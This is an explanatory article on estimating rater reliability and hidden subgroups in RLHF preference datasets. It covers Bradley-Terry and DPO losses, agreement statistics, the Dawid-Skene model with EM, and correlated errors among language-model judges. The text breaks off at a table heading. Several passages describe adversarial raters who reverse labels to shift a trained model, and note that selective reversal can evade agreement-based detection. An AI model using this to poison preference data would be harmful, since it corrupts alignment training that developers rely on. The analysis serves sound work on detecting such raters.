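# Modeling annotator reliability and hidden subgroups in preference datasets

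## What does a preference dataset record, and what does a single preference model assume about its raters?

A preference dataset records the choices people make between outputs of an AI model. Companies first train a language model to continue text, then use preference data to steer it toward answers people like better, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who make the choices are called raters or annotators. They differ in attention, knowledge and taste, and a few may have reasons to lie, but there is no answer key to check their choices against.

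Some statistical models estimate each rater's reliability from the labels alone, without an answer key. Others infer hidden subgroups, which are sets of raters with similar preferences whose membership the dataset doesn't record. Standard training doesn't estimate rater reliability or look for subgroups.

### From a choice to a trained model

A comparison consists of one prompt and two responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which a developer samples both responses from a language model, shows them to a rater and records which one the rater prefers as a preference label. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, contrasts a five-point scale, which has a tie in the middle, with the eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of Claude, which has no midpoint and so makes the rater favor one response. In practice,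 almost everyone then reduces the answer to "chosen" and "rejected", so "much better" and "slightly better" produce the same record.

The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, turns such choices into scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $\succ$ means "beats", and $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are 2.0 and 1.2, their difference is 0.8 and $\sigma(0.8) = 1/(1+0.449) = 0.69$, so the first response should win 69% of the time. Scores of 102.0 and 101.2 also differ by 0.8, so they give the same probability.

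A reward model is a neural network that computes $r$. Developers fit it by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, averaged over all labels, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. In the example, this loss is 0.37 if the rater chose the first response and 1.17 if the rater chose the second, so the less probable label changes the scores more during training. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model until its responses score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

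Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best language model under that penalized objective already implies a score for every response, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores on the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. For one label, this leaves:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \quad \text{where } s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

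Here $s_\theta(x,y)$ is the implied score, without the term that cancels. The model being trained, which has parameters $\theta$, assigns probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to response $y$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, usually the one training starts from, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from it. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model.

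### Where the rater drops out

Neither loss includes a variable for the rater. The data are triples $(x, y_w, y_l)$, so shuffling the raters' names across the labels would not change the trained model. This is a pooled model, meaning one preference model fitted to all labels as if a single person had given them.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, add the rater back to the model to find what must be true for the Bradley-Terry formula to hold. In their model, each response has a fixed true score. Rater $A$ perceives that score plus a personal bias, $b(x,y,A)$, and always picks the response with the higher total. The formula follows if the difference between the two biases is an independent draw from a standard logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve) for every comparison. The apparent randomness in the labels then comes entirely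 from the raters' biases.

Drawing a rater's bias afresh for each comparison is a strong assumption. It means that a rater's bias on one comparison doesn't predict their bias on the next, and anyone who reliably favors short answers violates it. The distribution also has the same width for every rater, so the model can't represent a rater who is noisier than the rest. Sun and colleagues add that other derivations lead to the same formula, so a good fit would not show that raters behave this way.

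Developers often take a majority vote before training. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, point out that DPO then treats a 3-to-2 vote exactly like a 5-to-0 vote. Keeping all five labels helps a little, since the fitted probability can settle near 60%. But at least three different populations produce 60% for response A:

- Every rater leans slightly toward A and picks it 60% of the time.
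- 60% of raters always pick A, and 40% always pick B.
- 20% of raters always pick A, and the other 80% toss a coin.

These need different remedies, but if each rater labels one comparison once, no number of labels can distinguish between them. The make-up of the population is then not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it. (Bradley-Terry scores have a harmless version of the same problem, as the 102.0 and 101.2 showed.) A rater's type is a latent variable here, because it affects the data but nobody observed it. We can reason from labels back to latent variables by comparing the likelihoods of different explanations. An explanation's likelihood is the probability it gives to the observed labels.

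Suppose each rater judges the comparison twice, without remembering the first answer. The probability of picking A both times is 0.36 in the first population, 0.60 in the second and 0.40 in the third. With enough raters, this difference lets us tell the three populations apart. Rater identifiers can also help, because under the second explanation the same raters may keep agreeing with one another across many comparisons.

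### What three datasets keep

A dataset's columns determine which questions about raters it can be used to answer. Three public datasets show how much these columns vary. The figures for MultiPref come from *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), those for HelpSteer2 from *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), and those for PRISM from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024).

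| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 10,461 comparisons on 5,323 prompts | 10,681 prompts, two responses each | 8,011 conversations, 68,371 scored responses |
| Raters | 227 | about 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Raters per item | four | three to five | one |
| What the rater gives | a choice, with strength; ties allowed | scores from 0 to 4 on five attributes | a slider position from 1 to 100 |
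| Rater identifier | yes | not in the original release | yes, with a survey profile |

MultiPref comes closest to recording what models of raters need. Each comparison has four labels, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. *RE-PO* (2025), a training method that weights raters by estimated reliability, could estimate a separate reliability for each of the 227 raters because the dataset includes their identifiers. The timing data that Kaufmann and colleagues describe show how long a rater spent on each label. Without a date and hour, nobody can check whether a rater's judgment drifted over a long shift. The durations were also a poor guide to how strong a preference was, perhaps because raters had to fill in several other fields, including justifications, before moving on.

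Nvidia released HelpSteer2 with the scores already aggregated. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, later released the individual annotations, so we can now see how much raters disagreed on each prompt. Seeing whether the same person keeps dissenting also requires an identifier for each rater.

PRISM has nearly the opposite gap. It links each score to a pseudonymous person with a detailed profile, but, as Jha (2026) notes in *Whose Gold?*, no two people rated the same item. Participants, who were born in 75 countries, wrote their own prompts, many of them about values or controversial subjects, and scored responses from up to four models. When two raters seem to disagree, their prompts also differ, so any comparison between them has to rely on a model of the text.

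Ties tend to be left out of the training data. After Kaufmann and colleagues removed very long texts from MultiPref, 26.32% of the remaining labels were ties, which they also dropped from training. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected direct choices to go with the HelpSteer2 scores and allowed no ties, to discourage raters from staying neutral. Opposing labels still averaged to zero on 22% of the samples, and the team excluded those too.

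### How often raters agree

Suppose that two raters pick the same response 70% of the time. That sounds decent until one remembers that two people tossing coins would match 50% of the time. Chance-corrected measures, the kappa family, rescale for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement is $p_o$, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the raters kept their usual mix of answers but assigned them at random. A kappa of zero means chance-level agreement, and a kappa of one means perfect agreement. If $p_e$ is 0.5, 70% agreement gives a kappa of (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

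Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one answer dominates. In one check in *PairPref* (2026), two people reviewing test materials agreed on 97.75% of items. They passed almost everything, so they would have agreed on 97.77% by chance, and kappa was -0.010. Their agreement gave no evidence that they would have picked out the same bad item. Chance agreement falls when raters have more options. In *SocialArena* (2026), all three raters chose the same one of four answers on 39.18% of items, compared with 6.25% for uniform guessing. That baseline is easy to exceed, though, because raters who favor some options will match more often than uniform guessers even when they choose blindly.

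Published kappas for general preference data run from below 0.3 to nearly 0.9, and much of that spread comes from filtering. Zhang and colleagues kept every annotation and found 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, using a weighted kappa that counts wide disagreements more than narrow ones. The HelpSteer2-Preference labels had a kappa of 0.489 before filtering. Wang and colleagues then kept the three most similar labels on each comparison and discarded comparisons where those three still differed widely, which raised kappa to 0.843. Removing comparisons whose labels averaged near zero raised it to 0.878. A high kappa on labels selected for agreement is little evidence of how much the raters agreed. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a successor with 40,476 samples, has a kappa above 0.8 in every subset, and the same caution applies if its labels were filtered similarly.

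For the original HelpSteer2 scores, the vendor also removed raters who consistently disagreed with others, which is a crude way to estimate competence from agreement. The various rounds of filtering removed roughly half of all annotations. Clear criteria probably help too. Raters for *LegalRewardBench* (2026) follow a detailed rubric, and agreement was around 80% in a double-blind recheck of 5% of its pairs.

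Jha found that even the two experts on a MultiPref comparison gave different labels 50.1% of the time. On the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed and the two crowdworkers agreed, the pairs chose opposite winners in 9.2% of cases. Ordinary error could explain these reversals, so they don't by themselves show that experts and crowdworkers want different things. If all four raters independently picked the wrong side one time in five, and nobody used ties, the pairs would choose opposite winners in about 11% of such cases.

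Raters also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same comparisons again after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 cases. When their first preference was slight, they did so in only 17 of 29 cases (58.6%). The sample is small, but it suggests that a substantial part of the disagreement between raters would remain even if they all had the same tastes. The stated strength of a preference helps somewhat in identifying unreliable labels. In an analysis of HelpSteer3 in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), agreement with a held-out rater was 3.65 percentage points higher on comparisons with stronger judgments.

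### Four kinds of rater

Defining raters by motive is of little use to someone who has only their labels, so it helps to ask what pattern each kind of rater would leave. A careful rater reads both responses and mostly picks the one that other careful raters favor. A careless rater makes little effort, so their labels carry little information. An adversarial rater deliberately gives false labels to change the result. A divergent rater is as careful as anyone but consistently differs from most raters in their preferences or their reading of the task.

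Some invented numbers make the patterns concrete. Let careful raters pick the favored response 80% of the time, with independent slips. Let the careless rater toss a coin, the adversary reverse every careful judgment, and the divergent rater side against the majority on half of all comparisons, say those where a long answer meets a short one. The rates of agreement are then:

| Rater | With own earlier label | With a careful rater | With another of the same kind |
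|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Careless | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Adversarial | 68% | 32% | 68% |
| Divergent | 68% | 50% | 68% |

A careless rater and a rater with different standards look the same when each is compared with a careful rater. A rule that removes people for low agreement with others would remove both. Differing standards may well be common, since Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements they examined to matters such as preferred length or an ambiguous prompt. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of one rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each may rate consistently over time.

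Repeated comparisons separate the two rows imperfectly. A careless rater who always clicks the left-hand response will look perfectly consistent unless the order changes between sessions, while a conscientious rater with no settled opinion will look careless. The adversary is even harder to identify, because one who reverses labels only when a long answer is compared with a short one would match the divergent row in every column. Telling those two apart requires information from outside the labels, such as who the rater is or what they stand to gain.

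## How can a rater's competence be estimated when nobody knows the right answers?

Estimating competence without an answer key requires two assumptions. The single-truth assumption is that each comparison has one correct answer and any other answer is an error. Conditional independence means that, once the correct answer is fixed, knowing one rater's errors doesn't help predict another's. If both hold, raters can agree more often than chance only if their labels depend on the correct answer, so the amount of agreement measures how strong that dependence is. Competence here means only how closely a rater follows the answer that the model treats as correct, which may not actually be correct.

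### Accuracy from agreement alone

A label is +1 if it favors the left response and −1 if it favors the right. Suppose the developer shuffles the sides, so that each is correct half the time, and suppose that a rater is equally accurate whichever side is correct. If rater $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, let $b_i = 2p_i - 1$. Then $b_i$ is 1 for a rater who is always right, 0 for one who guesses at random, and −1 for one who is always wrong.

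Let $G$ be the unknown correct answer, also coded as ±1, and $X_i$ the rater's label. The product $X_iG$ is +1 when the rater is right and −1 when the rater is wrong, so its mean is $b_i$. Since $G^2 = 1$, we can write $X_1X_2$ as $(X_1G)(X_2G)$, and conditional independence lets us multiply the two means:

$$E[X_1X_2] = b_1b_2$$

The correct answer no longer appears in the equation. The left-hand side is the share of comparisons on which the two raters agree minus the share on which they disagree, which we can calculate from the labels alone.

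Suppose three raters label the same large set of comparisons. The first and second agree on 74% of them, which gives a mean product of 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48. The first and third agree on 66% (0.32), and the second and third on 62% (0.24). Then:

$$b_1^2 = \frac{(b_1b_2)(b_1b_3)}{b_2b_3} = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64$$

So $b_1$ is 0.8, $b_2$ is 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 and $b_3$ is 0.32/0.8 = 0.4. Without knowing any of the correct answers, we can work out that the three raters are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time.

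Two raters would not have been enough, because a product of 0.48 fits accuracies of 98% and 75% as well as it fits 90% and 80%. The third rater's labels must also be informative, since the products for a rater who guesses at random are all zero. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, estimate each rater's competence using the two other raters whose labels are most strongly correlated with each other, and prove how much data this requires. The number of comparisons needed grows with the inverse fourth power of those two raters' typical $b$. Replacing two 80% raters with two 65% raters halves $b$ from 0.6 to 0.3, which raises the number needed roughly sixteenfold.

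Real raters may favor one side. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, derived a version of the identity that allows for this and for unbalanced answers:

$$\text{Cov}(X_i, X_j) = (1 - c^2)(2a_i - 1)(2a_j - 1)$$

The covariance is the mean product of two raters' labels minus the product of their average labels. The imbalance $c$ is the share of comparisons where left is correct minus the share where right is correct. The balanced accuracy $a_i$ is the average of rater $i$'s accuracies on those two sets of comparisons. A rater who always clicks left scores 100% on the first set and 0% on the second, so their balanced accuracy is 50% and their covariance with every other rater is zero.

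Few preference datasets allow such a calculation directly. Even in MultiPref, which has both overlapping labels and rater identifiers, any two of the 227 raters would have only two or three comparisons in common if the raters shared them evenly. Using such small overlaps requires fitting one model to all the raters at once.

### The Dawid-Skene model

The standard model of this kind comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to estimate clinicians' error rates from patient records when nobody knew the patient's true condition. In one of their datasets, anaesthetists rated the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale.

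In their model, each rater has a confusion matrix, a table with one row for each possible correct answer. Each row gives the probabilities of the labels the rater might choose when that answer is correct. A rater who tends to click left might choose left 95% of the time when left is correct and 30% of the time when right is correct. As Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2013) note in *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data*, a scale with $K$ points needs $K(K-1)$ free parameters per rater, which is 2 for a choice between two responses and 20 for a five-point scale.

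Let $\pi_k$ be the share of items whose correct answer is $k$, and let $\theta_{j,k,l}$ be the probability that rater $j$ gives label $l$ when $k$ is correct. If $y_{ij}$ is rater $j$'s label on item $i$, the likelihood of all the labels is:

$$P(y \mid \theta, \pi) = \prod_i \sum_k \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}$$

For each possible correct answer to an item, the formula multiplies the probabilities of the raters' labels given that answer. It then adds up these products, weighting each by how common the answer is. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the raters' labels are conditionally independent given the correct answer.

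If we knew the correct answers, we could get the confusion matrices by counting. If we knew the matrices, we could work out the probable answers. Expectation-maximization (EM) alternates between the two:

1. Guess the correct answers, usually by majority vote.
2. Count each rater's labels against the current answers to estimate $\theta$, and average the answers to estimate $\pi$.
3. Recompute the probability that $k$ is the correct answer to item $i$:

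$$q_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}}{\sum_m \pi_m \prod_j \theta_{j,m,y_{ij}}}$$

4. Return to step 2, letting each item count toward each answer in proportion to $q_{ik}$, and stop when the numbers settle.

Here is one round on invented data. Five raters judge ten comparisons and choose the left (L) or right (R) response. To keep the arithmetic short, each rater has a single accuracy instead of a full matrix, and each side has a prior probability of one half.

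| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Matches majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | L | L | L | R | R | R | L | R | L | R | 9 |
| Ben | L | L | L | R | R | R | L | R | L | R | 9 |
| Cal | L | L | R | R | R | L | R | L | L | L | 6 |
| Dee | L | R | L | R | L | R | R | R | R | L | 6 |
| Eve | R | L | L | L | R | R | L | L | R | L | 6 |
| **Majority** | L | L | L | R | R | R | L | R | L | L | |

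Scoring each rater against the majority answer gives Ann and Ben an accuracy of 90% and the other three 60%. In comparison 10, Ann and Ben chose R but were outvoted by Cal, Dee and Eve, who chose L. If R is correct, two 90% raters were right and three 60% raters were wrong, which has probability 0.9² × 0.4³ = 0.0518. If L is correct, the probability of these labels is 0.1² × 0.6³ = 0.00216. R is 24 times as likely, so its probability is 24/25, or 96%, and the model's answer is R despite the majority vote. The other nine majority answers keep probabilities of at least 98%. Recalculating the raters' accuracies with these probabilities raises Ann and Ben to 98.6% and lowers the others to 50.4%.

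We can also describe the result as a weighted vote in which a rater with accuracy $p$ has weight $\ln(p/(1-p))$. A rater who is 90% accurate has a weight of 2.20 and one who is 60% accurate has 0.41, so Ann and Ben win 4.39 to 1.22. Bonald and Combes prove that when the accuracies are known and errors are independent, no other rule makes fewer mistakes on average. Coin-tossers get a weight of zero, and a rater who is right only 30% of the time gets −0.85, so their labels count in reverse. RE-PO applies a related idea during language-model training.

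EM has two practical weaknesses. First, although each round raises the likelihood, EM can settle on a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Parisi and colleagues point out that this can happen when EM starts from a majority vote, and they found that starting from their covariance method worked better on several real datasets. Second, EM tends to produce extreme estimates. Running more rounds on the table above pushes the estimates for Ann and Ben to exactly 100%, which makes their weights infinite, so no number of dissenting raters could outvote them. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) note in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* that probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 also appear in the 1979 paper.

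### Raters with few labels

A prior keeps the model from overestimating a rater's accuracy because of a few lucky labels. Pullin and colleagues' software starts each row of a rater's confusion matrix with the equivalent of eight imaginary labels, 60% of them correct. If we add eight such labels to each rater in the example, Ann's first-round accuracy falls from 90% to (9 + 4.8)/18 = 77%, while Cal's stays at 60%. The probability of R on comparison 10 drops from 96% to 76%. R is still more likely than the majority's choice, but ten comparisons no longer make it nearly certain. The imaginary labels would have little effect on a rater with a thousand real ones.

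A hierarchical version, which Pullin and colleagues credit to Paun and colleagues (2018), estimates the prior from the data. It treats the raters' confusion matrices as draws from a shared distribution, so the estimate for a new rater starts near the average and moves away as evidence accumulates. In Paun and colleagues' tests, this generally predicted the correct answers better than the original model. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) addresses the same overfitting by having raters share all or part of a confusion matrix. The drawback is that a rater who is truly unusual but has given few labels will look ordinary.

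### Hard items and lazy moments

Dawid-Skene gives a rater the same chance of error on every item with the same correct answer. That is hard to believe of preference data, where some pairs contain an obvious blunder and others contain two nearly identical answers. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues addressed this in *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009) with a model called GLAD, which estimates the difficulty of each item along with the expertise of each rater. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, go further and borrow a formula from educational testing:

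$$P(\text{rater } j \text{ is right on item } i) = \lambda_i + (1 - \lambda_i)\,\sigma\big(\delta_i(\alpha_j - \beta_i)\big)$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the rater's ability and $\beta_i$ is the item's difficulty. The discrimination $\delta_i$ sets how sharply the item separates strong raters from weak ones, and $\lambda_i$ is the chance of getting it right by guessing. With no guessing and $\delta_i = 1$, a rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item of difficulty 0 and 27% of the time on one of difficulty 3. Without guessing, then, very hard items in this model mislead even good raters, who do worse on them than a coin flip. If $\lambda_i$ is 0.5, the 27% becomes 63%. GLAD multiplies ability by an item factor instead of subtracting a difficulty, so a rater who is better than chance never falls below 50%.

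Han and colleagues tested 18 versions of the model on about 4,000 dental X-rays, each of which five dentists had checked for early decay. They simulated datasets from each fitted version and compared them with the real data. Dawid-Skene reproduced how often each dentist reported decay (p = 0.46), but not how the positive votes were spread over the X-rays (p < 0.001). Only three versions met the paper's standard on both checks, and all three subtract a difficulty for each item. On sentence pairs labeled by nearly 200 online workers, Dawid-Skene again predicted too many split votes.

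When votes split less often than the model predicts, it is a sign that raters' errors are not independent. If some items are easy for everyone and others hard for everyone, errors concentrate on the hard ones even though no rater has influenced another. Adding item difficulty to the model restores independence, provided that difficulty is the only cause the errors share. In a preference dataset, an item is often hard because the two responses are about equally good, which a Bradley-Terry model can represent as a small difference in scores.

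Raters also answer carelessly at times. *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy et al., 2013) models this by assuming that, for each label, rater $j$ gives the correct answer with probability $t_j$ and otherwise spams. A spamming rater ignores the item and draws a label from a personal habit, such as "usually left". With $K$ possible labels, MACE needs only $K$ free parameters per rater, while a full confusion matrix needs $K(K-1)$.

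With only two options, however, the spamming state could represent either guessing or honest mistakes. Someone who reads 60% of the comparisons and tosses a coin for the rest is right 60% + 20% = 80% of the time. So is someone who reads all of them but gets one in five wrong, and if that error rate is the same whichever option is correct, the two raters have identical confusion matrices. Longer scales help somewhat, because a spammer's labels don't depend on the correct answer, while an honest mistake is usually close to it.

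### Most raters must be better than chance

In the three-rater example, accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% fit exactly as well as 90%, 80% and 70%, because every $b$ changes sign and every product stays the same. Dawid-Skene has the same ambiguity, since reversing every correct answer and adjusting the prior and the confusion matrices to match leaves the likelihood unchanged. More data of the same kind can't show which version is right.

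Researchers settle this by making assumptions about the raters. Parisi and colleagues assume that most raters beat chance, and Bonald and Combes assume that the average $b$ is positive. Han and colleagues make the stronger assumption that every rater beats chance, but warn against it when some raters are adversarial. They describe handling a pool with an adversarial majority as an open problem.

It is a mild assumption that most clinicians diagnose better than chance, but preferences may have no right answer. In that case, the model treats whatever its raters most consistently agree on as correct. If most of a pool reliably prefers longer answers, the model will rate the people who love length as experts and give a low or negative weight to a careful person who likes brevity.

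A case in Bonald and Combes's proof shows that identifying the competent raters can depend on very weak evidence. Two strong raters always lean one way, two equally strong raters lean the other way, and everyone else is close to guessing. Swapping which pair is right leaves the correlations among these four unchanged. The only evidence about which pair is right is each pair's faint correlation with the near-guessers, and the fainter it is, the more comparisons it takes to detect.

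Outside information can replace the assumption. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) uses Dawid-Skene to combine labels from two language models that classified code comments. Even with two categories, two raters produce only three independent frequencies, while Dawid-Skene has five unknowns, so the labels alone could not have determined the models' confusion matrices. The researchers therefore started EM from 400 human labels and added priors that favor accurate raters.

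### Shared errors look like competence

Ann and Ben gave identical labels on all ten comparisons, and EM produced near-perfect competence estimates for both. If Ben had copied Ann, or if both had always picked the response with bullet points, the table and every number derived from it would have been the same.

The agreement identity shows how much shared errors can distort the estimates. If three raters are each right 70% of the time and make errors independently, $b$ is 0.4 and each product should be 0.16. If the second rater instead copies the first, the product for that pair becomes 1, while their products with the third rater remain 0.16. The formula then overestimates the first two raters' accuracy at 100% and underestimates the third's at 58%. If the second rater copies only half the time, the estimates are 88% and 61%.

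Three raters usually aren't enough to detect the problem, because some three values of $b$ will almost always fit the three products. Four raters give six products, which is enough for a check. If errors are independent, $b_1b_2 \times b_3b_4$ must equal $b_1b_3 \times b_2b_4$. In the copying example with a fourth independent 70% rater, the left side is 1 × 0.16 = 0.16 and the right side is 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.026. The mismatch shows that the errors aren't independent, but it doesn't by itself show whether raters 1 and 2 share errors or raters 3 and 4 do.

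Adding raters does not necessarily fix the errors that come from assuming they vote independently. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) constructs a case where every rater beats chance, yet a rule that assumes independence gets a fixed share of items wrong however many raters are added. When the correct answer is "yes", the raters vote as a bloc that is usually right but sometimes wrong. When it is "no", they vote separately and lean toward "no". The independence rule treats a wrong bloc as overwhelming evidence for "no", while a better rule answers "yes" whenever the vote is nearly unanimous in either direction. That rule doesn't work for shuffled preference comparisons, because left and right are interchangeable and a bloc is equally likely to form on either side.

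### Language models as raters

Developers now collect many preference labels from language models, which they usually call judges. It's cheap to ask ten models, and tempting to treat them as ten opinions. Several recent studies have measured how many opinions they are really worth, using:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. $n_{\text{eff}}$ equals $n$ if errors are independent and 1 if all judges make the same errors.

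*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models as judges on 1,000 items from MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The models came from seven families and included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges like them could not have raised that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step slightly increased the correlation.

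Newer, more accurate judges still make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 preference pairs. The three averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes them worth about 1.4 independent judges. Ten smaller open-weight judges, tested on a larger set of pairs from the same benchmark, were worth about 3.5 independent judges. The smaller models were much less accurate, so they aren't a better panel, but agreement among them adds more to a single model's judgment than agreement among the three strong models does.

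Using models from different companies does not make their errors independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between frontier judges from different providers (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40). *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automatic judge.

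Shared difficulty explains only a little of this. Kohli predicted how accurate the panel would be if judges erred independently within groups of similarly difficult items, and the real panel fell 22 percentage points short. Shared difficulty accounted for 6.8% of that shortfall. Some of the shared errors may not be real errors, because Kohli scored judges against a human majority, and on an ambiguous item a model can be marked wrong for choosing a defensible minority reading. But ambiguity can't explain all of them, since the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones, a small increase, when the analysis was restricted to items where at least 80% of people agreed. People share errors too. By Kohli's rougher estimate, ten human labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones.

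Competence models do little to repair the damage. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Kohli's nine judges on three language-inference tests and on RewardBench, a set of preference pairs.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
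| Predicted if errors were independent | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

On MNLI, Dawid-Skene did worse than counting votes, as we would expect if it counted shared mistakes as evidence of competence. The best single judge matched or beat both methods in almost every case, but identifying that judge requires correct answers.

Modeling the dependence directly looks more promising. Balasubramanian and colleagues add a term for each pair of judges that captures their tendency to vote together, and estimate it without knowing the correct answers. They tested a version that uses the same pair terms for both possible answers, with six language models as judges. It judged whether a passage answers a question with 88% accuracy, compared with 82% for a weighted vote that assumes the judges are independent. It gained 5 points at detecting toxic comments and 3 at spotting faulty summaries. None of these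 tasks involves preferences, and each has a more definite answer than "which response is better?"

A single correlation figure can also mislead. Hossain and colleagues altered an answer key so that judges with a strong bias toward one side tended to be wrong together. The judges' measured worth rose from 3.4 to 6.0 independent votes, even though their consensus became less reliable. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking voting rules against trusted labels when choosing one for a particular panel. Their own methods need about 100 such labels.

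## How is competence built into models of pairwise comparison?

Dawid-Skene treats each item as a separate question with its own hidden answer. That wastes information when the items are comparisons, because the same document or response can appear in many of them. In a standard test set for ranking methods, crowdworkers judged which of two passages was harder to read. Its 490 passages form 119,805 possible pairs, and Dawid-Skene would have to infer a separate answer for each. A Bradley-Terry model replaces these answers with 490 scores, one per passage. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, it can also infer that A probably beats C, even if nobody compared A with C.

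The gap between two responses' scores also reflects how hard they are to compare. When the scores are nearly equal, excellent raters will also split almost evenly, and counting half of their choices as errors would make them look incompetent. We therefore have to account for the score gaps when judging raters, while estimating those gaps from the same raters' labels.

### Two ways to add a rater

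Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced a model called Crowd-BT. It mixes the Bradley-Terry probability with its reverse. If response 1 has a score $\Delta$ higher than response 2, rater $k$ prefers it with probability:

$$P_k(y_1 \succ y_2) = \eta_k\,\sigma(\Delta) + (1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(-\Delta)$$

We can picture the rater forming a Bradley-Terry judgment, then reporting it with probability $\eta_k$ and the opposite otherwise. If $\eta_k$ is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. If it is 0.5, the rater is equally likely to choose either response whatever their scores, so the rater's labels have no effect on the estimated scores. If it is 0, each label counts as a vote for the response the rater rejected. Chen and colleagues point out that such a rater may have misunderstood the instructions.

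The number $\eta_k$ isn't the rater's accuracy, because even a fully reliable rater doesn't always prefer the higher-scored item, as *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (2016) notes. The paper describes Crowd-BT as a combination of Dawid-Skene and Bradley-Terry.

The Boltzmann-rational model instead multiplies the score gap by the rater's competence, $\beta_k$:

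$$P_k(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(\beta_k \Delta)$$

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, derived this formula from a model of perception. Each rater perceives an item's true score plus random noise, and the noise shrinks as $\beta_k$ grows. They call this model HBTL and a similar one with normally distributed noise HTCV. A rater with a $\beta_k$ of 0 chooses at random. A negative value describes an adversary, who may be very precise but favors the lower-scoring item.

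The table shows how often three raters choose the better response.

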